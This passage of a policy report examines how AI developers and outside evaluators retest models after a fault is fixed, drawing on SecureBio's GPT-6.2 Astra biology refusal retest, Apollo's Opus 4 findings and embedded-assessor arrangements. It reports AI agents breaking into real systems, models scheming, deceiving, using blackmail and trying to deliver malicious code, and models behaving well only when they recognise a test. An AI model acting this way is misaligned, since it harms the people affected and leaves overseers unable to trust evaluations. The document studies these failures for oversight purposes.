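Old records also show how a model behaves outside tests designed to find a particular fault. After discovering a fourth incident in which Claude had broken into real systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its evaluations, training and internal logs. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the four known incidents and no others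 as severe. An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth because it left out some runs with internet access. A developer could search the repaired model's training runs for the old fault in the same way.

### How far to trust an improvement

There is a good case that most of the improvements are real, because they appear in tests written after training, in simulations of ordinary work and in results from several evaluators. The models would also have to recognise tests very often for recognition to explain the improvements. If Astra were as prone to serious misconduct as Sol when it suspected nothing, and never misbehaved when it suspected a test, it would have to suspect a test in about 55% of the simulated tasks to halve the flags as it did. It mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of them. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details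 models’ ‘biased reasoning’* quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the behaviours in its incidents "have changed considerably as our training has evolved".

However, the 55% figure assumes that suspicion is spread evenly over the tasks. Serious misconduct arises in a tiny share of them, probably the ones with an obvious temptation. An obvious temptation also makes a task look like a test. If Astra were suspicious mainly in those tasks, a much lower overall rate of suspicion would be enough.

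The results for Mythos 5 are the strongest reason for caution. Anthropic's assessment had rated its behaviour as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but in the institute's scenarios Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, compared with 8% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue, so its true rate may be higher. Anthropic's broad set of tests had missed a large difference in one kind of situation. Mythos 5 seldom mentioned alignment tests in that situation, so a model recognising that it is being tested is only one way a good score can mislead.

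Training rewards a model for how it behaves while being graded, so it favours consistent good behaviour and good behaviour only under observation equally. Models already distinguish tests from real use internally, so learning to behave well only during tests may take little extra learning. This weakens the argument for trusting the improvements on the grounds that simply behaving well is easier to learn.

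If a fault is frequent and does little harm, a developer can reasonably accept a pass on fresh scenarios and correct any mistake during a staged release. If it is rare and severe, the developer should keep the protections around the model as strong as if the fault were still there, because the available checks can't justify removing them. Before the retest, the developer should also set a limit on how often the model can recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI says that tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded can be treated like tests that leaked into training. If the limit is 10% of runs and the model mentions a test in 40%, the developer should treat a good score as inconclusive and needs a more realistic test before it can call the model repaired.

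## Who retests, which version they test, and what they publish

A developer that retests its own model is judging its own work. Outside testers can help if they get the right version, enough time and permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had most of these when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026. It found a fault before release, reported it, and retested after OpenAI responded.

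### SecureBio and GPT-6.2 Astra

According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the group access on 26 October to several variants that shared one checkpoint but had different safeguards. One ran without the system-level classifiers for biology, so any refusal had to come from the model itself. Another, called "railfree", had neither the classifiers nor the model's own biological safeguards. Others had the product's full protections.

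SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October. With the classifiers off, OpenAI's earlier pre-release models had refused every request on one of its benchmarks, but the new variant refused only 2.1%. It sometimes replaced the dangerous part of the request with something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio still considered this a risk, because the same help could work for the dangerous version.

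OpenAI supplied updated configurations on 6 November, and SecureBio ran the benchmark again.

| Configuration | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Railfree | 0% |
| First variant, classifiers off | 2.1% |
| Updated variant, classifiers off | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% throughout |

SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later. The public summary followed on 2 December.

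An evaluator who could test only the finished product would have seen a perfect score both before and after the fix. But a jailbreak may get past the classifiers, and OpenAI can switch them off for approved customers. In either case, the first variant of the model would have refused almost nothing on this benchmark.

### What the perfect score establishes

The change from 2.1% to 100% is far too large to be luck. OpenAI also probably didn't train the model on the answers. Under its published principles, SecureBio gives developers only summary scores, forbids them to train on its tests and keeps some tasks entirely private. But OpenAI knew which benchmark the model had failed, and a model that refused everything on that subject would also score 100%.

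SecureBio's BioTIER test, which mixes harmless and high-risk biology questions, would expose this. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and properly answered 99% of the safe ones. In the opening overview of its GPT-6.2 Astra report, SecureBio mentions repeating only one test on the updated variant, the benchmark that had exposed the fault. The main knowledge scores come from the first variant, and the scores quoted for long, multi-step tasks come from the railfree one. Those tests measure ability, so there is little reason to repeat them after a change aimed at refusals. The tests most worth repeating are BioTIER and the questioning by SecureBio's virologists, because they measure willingness to help.

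The benchmark may also be small. A refusal rate of 2.1% could come from as few as 47 requests, and refusing all 47 would rule out only failure rates above about 6%. A perfect score on the benchmark's own wording would not show that the model would still refuse under a jailbreak. The model may also have refused partly because it recognised a test, which GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of doing than its predecessor.

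It is unclear what OpenAI changed. SecureBio describes the variants as sharing one checkpoint. If that includes the updated variant, OpenAI changed the refusals without retraining the model, as it has done with another product. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for approved biology laboratories, has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and no extra training. Yet it refused 9.4% of the questions on a biology test, while Astra refused 29.2%.

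The difference affects how much retesting OpenAI needed to do. A fine-tune would have required the wider retest described earlier. If OpenAI changed only a setting, the retest covers only copies with that setting switched on.

### Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic attributed much of this behavior to the snapshot's willingness to obey harmful instructions in a system prompt. Anthropic trained the model further and released it in May 2025, but Apollo apparently did not get to confirm that the problem was fixed.

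To its credit, Anthropic published Apollo's advice in the model's system card, but Apollo's results there concern the early snapshot. The evidence that the final version was better came from Anthropic's own alignment tests, so as far as the published record goes, Anthropic retested its own repair. The released model also often used blackmail in the test described earlier. This shows that a lot can still be wrong with a model after its developer has dealt with a fault an outsider reported, though it doesn't show that the repair failed, because the blackmail test was a different one.

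Rerunning Apollo's scenarios on the final version would have given better evidence than new tests by Anthropic, because Apollo already had the failed snapshot's results for comparison.

### Testing one version and releasing another

Outside testers need days or weeks, and developers usually keep training the model in the meantime, so the version outsiders test often differs slightly from the one people use.

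OpenAI's o1 is an early example. OpenAI published the o1 system card in December 2024, and readers noticed that o1 scored below its own preview version on several tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that the company had run its tests for dangerous abilities on an earlier checkpoint, which followed instructions less well. He said the released model was better than the card implied. Testing a weaker checkpoint for dangerous abilities makes a false pass more likely. Mowshowitz, who collected the exchange in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* on thezvi, asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model and had received no substantive answer two days later.

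xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is clearer. xAI states that its results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless it indicates otherwise, and that outside evaluators had an early snapshot. They tested its refusals and looked for deception and scheming. The card includes no figures from them and no account of what changed afterwards, so a reader can't tell whether their findings still apply.

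A test can use the right checkpoint and still miss part of the product. Grok 4.20 runs either as a single agent or as a group of agents, and xAI did much of its testing only on the single agent. In one test of openly malicious tasks, the single agent broke the rules 30% of the time, but the model card has no figure for the group.

A tool setting can have the same effect. Infobae reports that on 30 October 2026, OpenAI lowered one of Astra's biology scores from 61.6% to 59.2% because SecureBio's original figure came from a run with web search on, while the models in the comparison had no web search.

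A mismatch between the tested and released versions is a bigger problem in re-verification than in a first evaluation. A capability score for a slightly older checkpoint may be close enough, but a result from before the fix is evidence of the fault and can't show that the fix worked. SecureBio's retest nearly avoided this problem because OpenAI described the 6 November configurations as launch candidates, though OpenAI could still have changed something in the following eleven days.

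Freezing the model until every outsider has finished would ensure that they test the version that is released, but it would delay the release. A faster option is to let outsiders test early, then give them a day or two with the final version to repeat the tests the model failed and a random sample of the rest. They can also test the public product after launch and compare the scores, though not for a variant with its classifiers off, since the public can't use one.

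### Results before and after mitigation

SecureBio's figures are a good argument for publishing results both with and without safeguards, as Bowen and colleagues proposed in 2025. Readers need the result without safeguards to see the fault, and the production result to see what users will get. For a repaired model, the developer needs both results for the failed version and the modified one, because stronger safeguards can conceal a weaker model.

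*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports a small version of the comparison on four models. On questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75%. When the team turned the questions into openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Judged on knowledge alone, the two models would have seemed equally risky, although GPT-4o was much more likely to help. The knowledge scores are approximate because the team had no access to the models without safeguards and relied on questions mild enough to avoid refusals.

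Bowen and colleagues surveyed company practice and found that few companies published results both with and without protections. Google tested Gemini 1.5 only with its protections. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude without saying how low its refusal rate was, and gave no results for the protected model. Bowen and colleagues praised OpenAI for reporting both in the o1 system card, but OpenAI had run that card's tests for dangerous abilities on an earlier checkpoint than the one it released.

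Testing the same weights with fewer refusals can also settle, or nearly settle, what a model can do. One biology test left GPT-6 Astra's ability uncertain, with a range of 63–90%. Testing GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights but refuses less, narrowed the range to 78.3–85.0%, which still includes the 80% warning line.

One objection to publishing figures for an unprotected model is that criminals could learn from them which model is worth attacking. Bowen and colleagues would give the full results to approved government bodies and have companies publish, at a minimum, whether the model crossed a danger threshold. That minimum is probably too little for a repaired model, because a result of "below the threshold" both before and after the fix would hide a large change in either direction. Publishing the refusal rate as well would reveal little that an attacker could use.

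### Developers, contractors and embedded assessors

The developer can retest fastest and is the only party that can test every version. No outsider could repeat OpenAI's jailbreak searches after every small change. But the developer also chose the fix, wants to launch the model and decides what to publish.

An evaluator under contract brings tests that the developer didn't design, but the contract determines how much it can publish. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that evaluators need its approval to publish results from pre-release testing and that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Evaluators may freely publish tests of the released model, but those results come too late to influence the release.

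A developer with approval over a report doesn't always interfere with its findings. After OpenAI reviewed a post about the gpt-oss models, METR (2025) made one material edit, removing a reference to an unpublished draft, and changed none of its conclusions. SecureBio's rules don't allow a developer to redact a result for being unfavourable, and the 2.1% figure was published. But these rules don't help where a contract gives the developer a veto, and SecureBio needs approval to publish its current work for Anthropic.

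Embedded assessors work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with SecureBio in the lowest and METR in the highest.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and involves four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation of whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

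| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training records and researchers | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and transcripts |
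| What the company can keep out of the report | Narrowly defined information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor can do about it | Question the redactions publicly | Explain how they limit its conclusions | Disclose refused requests for access, and give the full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

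OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessments' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on thezvi, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

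METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came from an earlier project separate from the embedded one, gives some evidence of how redaction works when an evaluator has deep access. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details could help others speed up AI development. That reason is serious, but outsiders can't judge whether it applies to everything Anthropic removed.

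METR could still disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An embedded assessor re-verifying a model could learn things that a contractor can't, such as how many fixes were abandoned, whether test items had entered the training data, and who objected to the release. However, none of OpenAI's four assessors has the task of retesting a repaired model. Transluce's terms might even hinder re-verification. If a developer withholds a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and keeps it for internal use, Transluce can't publish the model's original scores, which any before-and-after comparison needs.

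The three kinds of retester work best together. The developer should run the full set of tests, the evaluator that found the fault should repeat its original test on the launch candidate, and an embedded assessor should check the history of attempts. If only one outside retest is possible, the evaluator that found the fault should do it.

### What the record should contain

Companies' published reports leave out much of what a reader needs. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations? (2025)* checked several of them against a list of reporting criteria. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19 for any test, and the Claude Opus 4 report at most 11 of 23.

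The law requires reports on some modified models, but not a record this detailed. The last column shows the information SecureBio's summary provides about GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Entry | What to write down | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Checkpoint, safeguards, tools and system prompt for the failed, retested and released versions | Configurations and dates, with a launch candidate as the retested version |
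| Original failure | Criterion, result, grader and saved transcripts | 2.1% refused with classifiers off, against 100% for earlier models |
| Change | What the developer altered, in the weights or outside them, and why it expected this to work | An "updated variant" |
| Tests | Those repeated, those omitted, and a reason for each omission | The failed benchmark, repeated |
| Results | Every run, with counts as well as percentages, including failed attempts at a fix | 100% refused, with and without classifiers |
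| Approval | The person who approved the release, the date, and any concession | A matter for OpenAI to record |

A product name is a poor way to identify a model version. A developer can instead use a hash, a short code computed from the weights file that changes if any weight changes. If the developer publishes the hash before the retest, an embedded assessor can later confirm that the released file is the one tested. The safeguards need their own version numbers, because the share of requests refused can be 2% or 100% with the same weights, depending on the safeguards.

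Developers have the most reason to leave out entries on skipped tests and failed attempts, since each makes a pass look weaker. A reader who sees only the successful retest can't tell whether it followed one attempt or fifteen. The developer can keep dangerous details and trade secrets in a private copy for regulators and assessors, as long as it marks each gap in the public copy and states whether the gap affects the conclusion.

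The developer also has to correct the record when someone finds an error after release, as with the web search setting. It should publish the old figure beside the new one, with the date and reason for the change, and check whether the model would still have passed with the corrected result.
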